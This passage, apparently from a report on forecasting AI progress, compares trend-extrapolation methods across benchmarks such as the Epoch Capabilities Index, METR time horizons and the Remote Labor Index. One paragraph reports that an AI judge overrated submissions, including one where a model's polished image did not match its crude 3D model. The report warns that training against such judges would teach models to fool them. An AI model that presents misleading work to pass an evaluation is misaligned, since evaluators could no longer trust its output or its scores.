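The forecast improved mainly because of the comparison with other benchmarks. Changing the scale alone would have made it worse, since extending the earlier gain on the logit scale gives 89%. Progress continued at 55% of its earlier pace when measured in points, close to Steinhardt's guess of 60%, but at only 39% on the logit scale.

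The resolution rules also helped the forecast that assumed a slowdown. Under looser rules, the straight-line forecast would have looked much better. The OpenAI paper included a method that scored about ten points higher, but it used training data that the question did not allow. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool for running code. This almost exactly matched the straight-line forecast, but it came after the deadline, and the question excluded calculators.

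Steinhardt made a second forecast the same day, for MMLU. He had three comparable results: 43.9% in July 2020, 60.0% in December 2021 and 67.5% in March 2022. The first and last give a gain of 1.2 points a month, but the last two give about 2 points. Over a year, these rates add 14 and 25 points. He used the lower rate and allowed for a milder slowdown, to 75% of the earlier pace, because researchers had been working on MMLU for longer and the large early gains seemed to be over. He then added an allowance for Minerva's better results on science questions. The outcome fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast.

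### Where the series should begin

A long window averages over more models, but it may include a period when progress was faster or slower. In METR (2026), for example, the time horizon doubles every 196 days if the series starts in 2019 and every 131 days if it starts in 2023. Those rates amount to growth of about 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold a year.

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

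Cotra had to choose between these windows on 14 January 2026, when she forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The leading model was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December 2026. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

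The 131-day doubling time, which METR published two weeks later, would have given about 40 hours, at the edge of Cotra's range. The choice of window therefore changes a one-year forecast by a factor of two. In early March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

The shortest window isn't necessarily the best. A doubling time estimated from a single year depends on a handful of models, and one unusually strong model at the end can shorten it considerably. A forecaster who can't tell which pace will continue can give some probability to each. Weighting 20 and 40 hours equally and averaging their logarithms gives a central forecast of about 28 hours, somewhat above Cotra's median.

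### Eight curves on four measures

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested which shape would have predicted later results best. The April 2026 study used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Form (t is time in years) | What it implies |
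|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a change of pace with the new kind of model |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | At most one change of pace, at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
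| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b e^(ct) | Growth in proportion to the level above a |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit as t approaches t₀ |

For time horizons, these curves describe the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means it grows faster than exponentially.

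A curve with more parameters will usually fit the past better, so the researchers compared how well each curve predicted later results. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later results. They then added one more observation, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this to the end of the series. They calculated errors for the next result and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and had chosen the six-month window beforehand as the main test. The tests started in January 2024 for time horizons, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML V2.

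The reasoning split did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. To test this ranking, the researchers removed one observation at a time, or 10% of the days in the daily series, and checked whether another curve did better. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study establishes that progress sped up but can't give a precise growth rate.

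A single line fitted the WeirdML V2 results best. The researchers suggest that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under limits as strict as this benchmark's. But they had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress.

The tests imitate forecasting, but the researchers chose their list of curves after the break. Someone extending the ECI in June 2024 would have had no reason to fit a separate line for a kind of model that didn't exist yet. The study is therefore better evidence about which curve to use now than about how well a forecaster could have done then. The smooth curves can bend upwards but not level off, so the study was not designed to detect a gradual slowdown.

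The split and the hyperbola give very different forecasts for the next few years. The pace stays constant under the split until something else changes, whereas under the hyperbola it keeps increasing, and the curve stops making sense as t approaches t₀. Good predictions six months ahead do little to decide between them, because the curves are close together over that period.

### Rival explanations of the 2024 break

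In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the change came before the first reasoning models. It fitted two connected straight lines to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines met on 8 April 2024. The ECI record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, with 90% ranges of 6 to 11 and 13 to 18. The two lines beat a single line in 80 to 90% of resampled data sets, depending on how heavily the test penalised extra parameters. The 90% range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini that September.

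The early date could come from requiring the lines to meet. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, without that requirement. The record rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 among the others. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. Forcing them to meet would therefore suggest a break months before o1-mini's release, even if nothing had changed until then.

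The individual scores do suggest that something changed earlier. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus held the record at 126.5, only 0.3 points higher. A year after that, GPT-4.5 reached 137.6, a gain of 11.1 points, although it was not a reasoning model. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points either way, so the contrast between the two years may be smaller than it looks. Still, a line rising by 6 points a year fits neither year well.

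Within a few months, developers let models do more computation before answering and used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI does not try to separate the effects of these changes. Reinforcement learning could have improved some models before any produced long chains of reasoning, which would fit the early date. A change in the mix of benchmarks could also have contributed.

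Another explanation is that the 2024 break came from OpenAI alone. In a late 2026 addition to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that OpenAI's models improved so much that they became the frontier, so the overall record followed their pace. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled as well.

The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 mostly support this. OpenAI's best score jumped 7.6 points in the five weeks between the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and o1-mini. Anthropic's best models gained about 11.5 points a year from July 2023 to October 2024 and a similar 13.5 points a year over the next eleven months. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, their pace was 22 points a year if the period ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but only 16 if it ends with Claude Opus 4.8, less than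 two weeks earlier. The second break may be real, but its size depends heavily on whether Fable 5 is included.

The best shape for a forecast depends on what caused the breaks. Some people attribute Anthropic's break to coding agents that help the company develop its next models. If they are right, better models should speed up the work further, and an upward-bending curve would be appropriate. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, only later. In that case, each company would have had a single change of pace, and a straight line from the most recent break would be the better guide.

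### The index at the end of 2027

The ECI record in November 2026 was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 and announced in an Epoch AI newsletter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, confirms that these two models lead the index. The line that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models, using data up to the start of September, gives 167.9 for 9 November, the day Claude Fable 5.2 came out. A forecaster who wants a value for 31 December 2027 can start from either number and add just under 14 months of progress:

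| Starting value, 9 November 2026 | At 14 points a year | At 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line, 167.9 | 184 | 175 |
| Record, 174 | 190 | 181 |

The answers span 15 points, or about 13 months of progress at the faster rate. The lowest is hard to believe, since it implies that the record would rise by only one point in nearly 14 months.

The right starting value depends on why the six-point gap exists. If Claude Fable 5.2 was unusually good for its date, later records should fall back towards the line, and a forecast that starts from 174 would tend to be too high. But none of the 13 models used to fit the line was more than about 2.2 points away from it, and GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder with 169, was also at least three points above the line in September. Two such records in a row suggest that the pace has increased or the level has shifted, though part of the gap could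 come from a recalculation of the index after September. A forecaster might reasonably put the median between 184 and 190, with a wider range above it than below.

Epoch AI also calculated a range for the next record. It refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index, then added the usual scatter of models around the line. For 1 January 2027, the line is at 169.95 and the 90% range runs from 166.2 to 176.4. The range for 9 November ended at 173.9, so Claude Fable 5.2 was at its upper edge.

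Such a range assumes that the trend continues. The corresponding range for models without reasoning extended up to 139.2 in mid-December 2024, when o1 scored 142.7. The score was above the range even though the researchers had fitted the trend line to data up to February 2025, which included later results.

Past projection errors give a better idea of the risk. The table below tests a crude rule, which is that the record will rise as much in the next year as it did in the last one, on the same published scores:

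| Date of projection | Record | Gain over the past year | Projection for a year later | Actual record | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 126.8 | 142.7 | +15.8 |
| 1 September 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 | 133.8 | 150.0 | +16.2 |
| 15 March 2025 | 142.7 | 16.2 | 158.8 | 158.6 | −0.3 |
| 1 September 2025 | 150.0 | 20.0 | 170.0 | 162.5 | −7.5 |

Both large errors come from the 2024 break, and the periods overlap, so the four tests count as far fewer than four independent ones. Adding the full spread of errors to the fitted line's 184 gives a range of about 176 to 200. This is much wider than a range based on scatter alone, because it allows for another break as large as the one in 2024. Someone who thinks such breaks are rare has reason to give the top of the range less weight, but dropping the first two rows would mean assuming that they can't happen again.

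A single year's gain is also sensitive to its endpoints. Applied on 9 November 2026, the crude rule gives 198 for November 2027, using a gain measured from the record of 150.3 on 9 November 2025. Nine days after that starting date, Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to 153.1. Measuring the gain from the new record would lower the projection by almost three points.

Scores for unreleased models can suggest how high the next record will be. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) cites an Anthropic post that reports a score of 186.3 for an internal model on AECI, a variant of the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on AECI. Neither score belongs in an ECI series, because AECI has its own scale. If the 6.9-point gap were the same on the ECI, releasing the internal model would raise the record to about 181. At the slower rate, the record would not reach that level until the end of 2027.

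### Time horizons at the end of 2027

Newsroom America's article on the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues reports that time horizons are still growing exponentially. It gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, which is close to METR's January estimate of 131 days. As a starting value, a forecaster can use the time horizon of one work week (40 hours) that press reports gave for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, about 15 months before the end of 2027.

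With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would grow 11-fold, to about 11 work weeks. With the long-run doubling time of 196 days it would reach about five weeks, and with 110 days about 18. The starting value of about one work week is consistent with the 131-day trend. From Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the horizon would have grown to 37 hours by September at 131 days per doubling, but only to about 25 hours at 196. This check is weak, because METR's new tasks differ from the old ones and the February figure was itself very uncertain.

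The shape of the curve matters more as the forecast gets longer. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. By the end of 2027 the horizon would be about 17 work weeks, compared with 11 under constant doubling, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After three years, the horizon would have grown about 330-fold under constant doubling and about 150,000-fold under accelerating doubling. The accelerating curve becomes infinite after 3.6 years, so the formula must fail before then.

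The doubling time changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, and changing the 131-day doubling time by 10% in either direction would give between 9 and 15 work weeks. Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. If part of the fast growth in 2024 came from models crossing that stretch, a trend that includes 2024 would overstate the pace at longer horizons.

### Training compute instead of dates

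Extrapolating a trend over time assumes that whatever drove progress will continue at the same rate. Growth in training compute is one of the main causes of progress, so a forecaster can instead fit a curve that relates scores to compute, then estimate how much compute developers will use by the date in question. If spending on training slowed down, the trend over time would overestimate scores, but the relation between compute and scores might still hold.

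David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well the scores of smaller language models predict those of larger ones, in work he published in 2023 and turned into a paper in January 2024. He used models from before the reasoning era. Across a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, were fairly good, with an average error of about 6 percentage points. His predictions for individual tasks were poor, with an average error of about 18 points.

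Later data support Owen's finding for models that share a training method. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Coder models in several sizes in September 2024. The scores Epoch AI published for them rise smoothly with size, from 107.2 for the model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to 112.7 for 7 billion and 116.1 for 14 billion. If all the models trained on the same amount of text, their training compute is proportional to their size. Extending the gain per doubling between the 7-billion and 14-billion models gives 120.0 for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters and actually scored 119.2.

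Across different training methods the relation breaks down. Epoch AI has published METR's time horizons beside estimates of training compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4, with horizons of 0.15 and 5.4 minutes, imply that ten times as much compute makes the horizon about seven times as long. The table extends that relation to four models from 2025:

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon |
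|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 min | 54 min |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 min | 42 min |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 14 min | 137 min |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 79 min | 110 min |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about a quarter of GPT-4's compute, yet its horizon was nearly eight times as long. Grok 4 was trained with more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and had a shorter horizon. The compute estimates are rough (GPT-5's could be from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP), but errors of that size can't explain predictions that are too low by a factor of 25 or more.

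Reasoning training accounts for part of the difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its reasoning model R1 on top of its V3 model, which raised total compute by about 18%. The ECI score rose from 133.1 to 139.7, and the time horizon rose from 18 to 27 minutes. Training compute also excludes the compute a reasoning model uses while answering.

Forecasters can allow for better methods by counting "effective" compute, which treats efficiency improvements as extra compute. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. From June 2024 to November 2025, the horizon of models trained with 3 to 4 × 10²⁴ operations rose 24-fold, from 2.2 minutes for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B to 54 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking. The sixfold rate and the slightly larger compute would explain about an 11-fold increase. The rest is within the very wide uncertainty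 of Ho and colleagues' estimate, or it may reflect a faster pace since reasoning models arrived.

This adjustment brings back the assumption the method was meant to avoid, because the forecaster has to extend the efficiency trend over time. The compute data are also getting worse as developers disclose less. For GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI's notes give compute figures inferred from the models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI kept those figures out of the main column, and if a forecaster used them to predict benchmark scores, the reasoning would be circular.

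## Choosing which past series are comparable with a future milestone

A forecast from past data depends on which past cases the forecaster counts. To predict the next record on a test of freelance work, a forecaster can use that test's earlier records, records on other tests of AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps using software tools), or benchmark records in general. Scores rose at a different pace in each group, so each group gives a different date for the same milestone.

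### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the statistics alone don't determine which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the main accounts of probability all have their own versions of it, though people often treat it as a problem only for frequency definitions.

Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, uses the example of how long Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, will live. One plausible reference class is North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. Another is Kim's family. His father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82, but his brother died at 46. A third is dictators of small countries. A closer class is dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only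 member.

Each of these classes comes from an idea about what might kill him. A demographer thinks of age and disease, and a political scientist thinks of coups. Manheim concludes that people need a model of the world before they can pick a class, so the outside view always contains some inside view.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can keep the problem of choosing a reference class small across many predictions, though they can't solve it for an individual case. A forecaster with several hundred benchmark questions could try different ways of choosing classes and keep the one with the smallest average error, but with only one question, they would have to argue for a particular class.

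### The dispute over the "outside view"

Some forecasters want to drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view". They point out that people say "outside view" when they use a reference class, but also when they extend a trend, defer to experts, average several models, correct for a suspected bias or dismiss a claim because it sounds strange. One critic roughly guesses that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class. Experiments support forecasting from close reference classes, but because of the shared name, people credit the same support to methods that nobody has tested in the same way. The critics would rather have people name the method they used, and they are right that the methods differ and that one can fail when another works.

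Another critic expected new names to make little difference, because people would still pick the class that gives the answer they want and then claim the authority of the method. In the experiments that support the outside view, the new case came from practically the same source as the old ones, as when people use past years to predict how late they will buy Christmas presents. The critic proposed that when a new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should expect it to work less well.

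The rule is useful because other people can check it, but applying it still takes judgement. Even with the presents, someone has to decide whether to count the last ten years or every year since childhood.

Defenders of the broader usage think loose classes still work better than trusting a detailed argument, which is what most people would otherwise do. Their example is a claim that AI systems reached the intelligence of insects just as computers reached the computing power of an insect's brain. If so, human-level AI might arrive as soon as computers matched the human brain's computing power. But researchers in the 1990s had already described earlier machines as insect-like, the defenders noted, so that impression had been a poor guide before. The reply was that some of those remarks were casual ways of calling a machine stupid. Removing them makes the class smaller and the warning weaker,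 but the remaining comparisons are still a reason to check the argument more carefully.

The defenders also cite forecasting tournaments, where every question had many possible reference classes and the better forecasters still benefited from using them. That is some evidence that choosing a class isn't hopeless. But most of those questions were about geopolitics over a few months or years, and had closer precedents than most AI milestones do.

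Manheim, a superforecaster (someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments), advises consulting several models and the reference classes that go with them. A good model can also change which quantity the forecaster compares. Tesla's share price was $1,800 when Manheim wrote, but for 90% of the previous year it had been between $200 and $1,000, so past prices made a bad reference class. Option prices already reflected the market's estimate of how far the stock might move. Manheim recalls using option prices in a tournament and easily beating superforecasters who had built their own models from historical data.

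Neither the post nor the discussion below it settles how to weight several reference classes. One commenter offered $100 to anyone who could solve that problem by the end of the following year. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing, but that a causal understanding of the problem helps more. Forecasters can at least answer the charge that they picked a convenient class if they write down their classes, and the reasons for them, before calculating any dates.

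### Tests of comparability

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a good benchmark for trying this out. It measures how often AI agents can complete paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page lists 240 projects in 23 fields, together worth more than $140,000. Scale, which built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects.

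To forecast when an agent will pass 80% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a forecaster should check whether a program can grade the answers on another benchmark before using that benchmark's rate of progress. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so developers can train far more cheaply on work that a program can grade. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 and, according to OpenAI, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but it scored 20.8% on RLI, which people grade.

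Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace RLI's human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge was tuned on older models and then tested on two new ones. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models almost correctly. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, that did not match its crude 3D model. An evaluator could discover the mismatch only by opening the 3D model file. Developers who trained against such a judge would partly be training models to fool it.

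Developers' effort matters too. The Angry Birds contest moved slowly partly because few people worked on it, so its record is a poor guide to a test that every large developer wants to do well on. RLI has become such a test, at least for Anthropic, which included it in the launch table for Claude Fable 5.2. The agents that set RLI's first scores came out before anyone could have aimed at the benchmark, so its early pace may understate its later pace, although the measured link between attention and saturation is weak among popular benchmarks.

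A series is also misleading if it had little room left to rise. The record on SWE-bench Verified went from 71.7% to 80.9% during 2025. At that pace on the logit scale, RLI would take more than three years to go from 41% to 80%, and would get there in 2030. But faulty problems may have held SWE-bench scores down. RLI's ceiling is uncertain too. A second competent freelancer would presumably lose some comparisons with the first, and if that happened in a quarter of projects, 80% would be above the level of a human professional.

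The tools and attempts allowed also affect whether a series is comparable. WeirdML V2's strict limits may be one reason its scores didn't start rising faster as the others did. RLI's limits have changed within the series. For the July 2026 results, agents had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with over 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models but $150 for Claude Fable 5, because its higher price would otherwise have cut off many projects. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results, so part of the rise since October 2025 came from the set-up.

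Safeguards can also change what an evaluator measures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, evaluators could count it as a failure or let Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its index. Two evaluators could therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

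Comparing task lengths makes sense where longer tasks are harder for AI. METR's time horizons rest on this relationship, which holds for software, but on RLI the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as human working time rose. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, while they may finish hours of coding work in minutes.

A rough calculation shows that the horizon greatly overpredicts the RLI score. GPT-6 Astra has a reported 50% horizon of about 40 hours. With an assumed slope of 0.6, METR's formula predicts 68% success on an 11.5-hour task, more than three times the model's actual RLI score. Given this error, a forecaster should ignore the formula's prediction of 80% success on such tasks in about April 2027.

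The last test is whether the series comes from the current technical period, which began when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Progress was slower before then. Cybench's rise during 2025 passes this test. OSWorld's rise only partly passes, because it began in April 2024. Older records in image recognition or game playing fail, though they may still help someone estimate how often sudden jumps occur.

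### RLI's own record

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the latest RLI score, 41.3%, which dates from 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The first score dates from the end of October 2025, so the record rose 38.8 points in 12.3 months, or about 3.2 points a month. At that pace, it would take until November 2027 to rise another 38.7 points.

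On the logit scale, 2.5% is −3.66, 41.3% is −0.35 and 80% is 1.39. The record rose by 3.31 in 12.3 months. At that rate, the remaining 1.74 to 80% would take about six and a half months, which puts the date in May 2027.

The two dates are half a year apart because the rise from 2.5% to 10% is only 7.5 percentage points but almost half of the total rise on the logit scale.

Two points make a weak trend. A line can always be drawn exactly through them, so they don't show how far scores usually stray from it. The first score is also only six projects out of 240, or 2.5%, and an agent of the same ability could easily have scored anything from 1% to 5% by chance. The logit date would be April 2027 with a first score of 1% and July 2027 with a first score of 5%. The 5% case also shows roughly what would happen to the date if the newer tools and the critic would have doubled the first agent's score.

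More scores help. The table dates each score by the model's release, though the end-of-September date for Claude Opus 5.5 is approximate. It omits models that held the record briefly, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%.

| Agent or model | Date | Score | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
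| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about end of September 2026 | 21.25% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Scale Labs' leaderboard lists the scores for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, along with GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, one project fewer than Opus 5.5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that US export controls interrupted Fable 5's evaluation after 218 projects. The model's first published score, 16.1%, therefore covered only those projects, and would have been 14.6% if all the missing projects had counted as failures. A data sheet with both 16.1% and 15.8% would include Fable 5 twice.

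A least-squares line through the six scores reaches 80% in July 2027 on the logit scale and in June 2028 in percentage points. Both dates are later than those from a line through only the first and last scores, because Fable 5.2's score is well above both least-squares lines.

The scores of about 21% show how much the projected dates depend on that one model. At the end of September, a line from the first score to the latest would have reached 80% in October 2027 on the logit scale and in August 2029 in percentage points. About six weeks later, Fable 5.2's score made those dates five months and 21 months earlier, respectively. The September lines implied scores of 26% and 24% for 9 November, both at least 15 points too low.

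Fable 5.2 may be an outlier, but it also improved on benchmarks other than RLI. In Anthropic's table, it beat Fable 5.1 by 37 points on a simulated version of the robotics benchmark RoboDojo, by 22 on a test of scientific research and by 20 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Anthropic ran RLI at "high" effort but used a higher setting for some of the model's other scores, so the model may be able to score above 41.3%.

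The jump also looks inconsistent with *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based work tasks and found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once. Both results can be right, because RLI gives no credit for part of a project. Suppose each project has ten independent parts and a client rejects it if any of them is poor. A model that gets each part right just under 86% of the time completes about 21% of projects, and at just under 92% it completes about 41%.

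If a task has ten parts and a system must get all of them right, it has to get each part right about 98% of the time to complete 80% of tasks. If ability on the parts rises steadily on the logit scale, extrapolating from the first and last scores gives October 2027 instead of May. The number of parts is invented, but the example shows that a causal account can change the forecast by months with no new data.

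### Other agent benchmarks

Forecasters can use the pace of progress on other benchmarks to estimate how quickly RLI scores will rise from their current level. Two obvious candidates are the economic benchmarks GDPval (OpenAI's test of professional tasks) and APEX-Agents (in which agents do multi-hour work in banking, law and consulting). *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) groups both with RLI and describes the tasks in all three as well defined and relatively self-contained.

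Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* reports a best APEX-Agents score of 49.6% when Fable 5 came out in June. By late September, the top score in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* was 75.5%, a gain of 0.31 a month on the logit scale. If RLI rose at the same rate, it would reach 80% in April 2027. The later score appears to come from version 1.1 of the benchmark and the earlier one may not, so a change in the tasks could explain some of the gain.

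Cybench scores rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, or 0.18 logits a month. At that rate, RLI would reach the milestone in September 2027. OSWorld scores rose from 12% in April 2024 to 72.6% in December 2025, or 0.15 logits a month, which gives October 2027. Programs can check the results on both benchmarks, which should have made progress on them easier than on RLI and would make these dates too early. OSWorld's earlier starting date would bias its estimate in the opposite direction.

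### All benchmarks, counted from release

The broadest class is based only on RLI's age, not its scores. In the earlier count of seven benchmarks, the estimated chance of passing 80% was 40% within 16 months of release and 81% within 22 months, after Laplace's correction. For RLI, those periods run to the end of February 2027 and the end of August 2027. The Kaplan–Meier median is also 22 months.

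A 40% chance of reaching 80% on RLI by February is hard to accept, since the record would have to nearly double in under four months. The reference class is too broad to account for that. Its closest member is FrontierMath, whose record thirteen months after release was 40.7%, close to RLI's after twelve. Within another nine months, a model had passed 80% on the corrected version of FrontierMath. The same interval would put RLI at 80% in August 2027. But FrontierMath differs from RLI in that a program checks its answers and developers had been competing on mathematics for years. Under the critic's rule, this comparison is an analogy.

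### Weighting the estimates

| What the forecaster extends | Date for 80% on RLI |
|---|---|
| Pace of APEX-Agents | April 2027 |
| RLI's first and last scores, logit scale | May 2027 |
| Six RLI scores, logit scale | July 2027 |
| All benchmarks, counted from release | August 2027 |
| Pace of Cybench | September 2027 |
| Pace of OSWorld | October 2027 |
| RLI's first and last scores, straight line | November 2027 |
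| Six RLI scores, straight line | June 2028 |

RLI's own record should get the most weight, because the projects and the human judging stayed the same even though the tools changed. The other agent benchmarks should come second and the count from release third. One reasonable split is 50%, 30% and 20%, in that order. Within RLI's own record, the logit estimates could get twice the weight of the straight-line estimates, which carry forward the slow pace of the months when scores were near zero. The three other agent benchmarks could share their weight equally.

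Adding up the weights in date order gives 10% by April 2027, 27% by May, 43% by July and 63% by August, so the median is August 2027. Doubling the weight of any one of the three groups leaves the median in July or August. The exact weights matter less here than including more than one group.

The spread of dates in the table is still too narrow to use as a range, because each date has its own error and the methods share some of their errors. In September, every estimate from RLI's own record would have been later, and none would have allowed for a jump to 41% in November. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) suspects that AI forecasters often don't have the correct hypothesis on their list, and gives the rise of large language models as an example that many observers missed. Reweighting the listed dates can't correct for a missing hypothesis,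 so some probability has to go outside their range. For RLI, a forecaster might keep the August median and put 10% before March 2027 and 10% after the end of 2028.

### When to widen a forecast instead of moving it

How much the classes should change a forecast depends on the distance between them. If each class has weight w, a central estimate m and a standard deviation s, and M is the weighted average of the central estimates, then the variance of the combined forecast is

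Σ w s² + Σ w (m − M)².

The first term is the ordinary uncertainty within each class, and the second comes from disagreement between classes.

Suppose the two September projections for RLI, about 13 and 35 months ahead, each have a standard deviation of four months. With equal weights, the average is 24 months, or September 2028. The combined variance is 16 + 121 = 137, nearly all of it from the disagreement between the projections, and the standard deviation is almost 12 months. September 2028 is unlikely under either projection, so it would be a mistake to treat the average as a best guess with a narrow range around it.

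In September, a forecaster who already expected 80% in late 2028 had no reason to change that date. The two projections fell on either side of it, and the only reason to prefer one was the choice of scale. The right response was to spread the probability over 2027 to 2029. By November, most of the projected dates, including several from other benchmarks, fell in 2027, so a forecaster still expecting late 2028 had reason to move the date earlier. The shift should be smaller than eight independent estimates would justify, because the same few models set many of the scores.

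For larger questions, estimates from different reference classes can stay far apart indefinitely. Manheim imagines how two people would choose a class for predicting the effect of AI over the next decade. The economist Robin Hanson would choose supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would choose the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match recent progress in computers. More data on either class would make its estimate more precise without bringing the two estimates together.

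When two reference classes seem equally likely to be right, a forecaster gets a higher log score on average by splitting the probability between them than by confidently choosing one. Suppose the two classes imply opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. A forecaster who gives each answer 50% scores −0.69 whatever happens. A forecaster who gives one class's answer 95% scores −0.05 if that class is right and −3.00 if it is wrong, an average of −1.52.

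## Milestones that benchmarks do not measure

Even if an AI agent scored 80% on the Remote Labor Index, freelancers would lose work to it only if clients hired it instead, which depends on habit and price as well as ability. To predict a real-world event like this, a forecaster needs either a record of the event itself, such as the number of freelancers hired each month, or a link from scores to the event, such as an estimate of how long clients take to switch once an agent is good enough.

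When a forecaster uses a benchmark score to predict a milestone such as a change in hiring, most of the error can come from estimating the lag between the two. Suppose the forecaster can predict the date of the score with a standard deviation of four months, and expects hiring to change two years later, with a standard deviation of 24 months for the lag. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation for the date of the hiring change is √(4² + 24²), or 24.3 months. Knowing the exact date of the score would only reduce that to 24 months.

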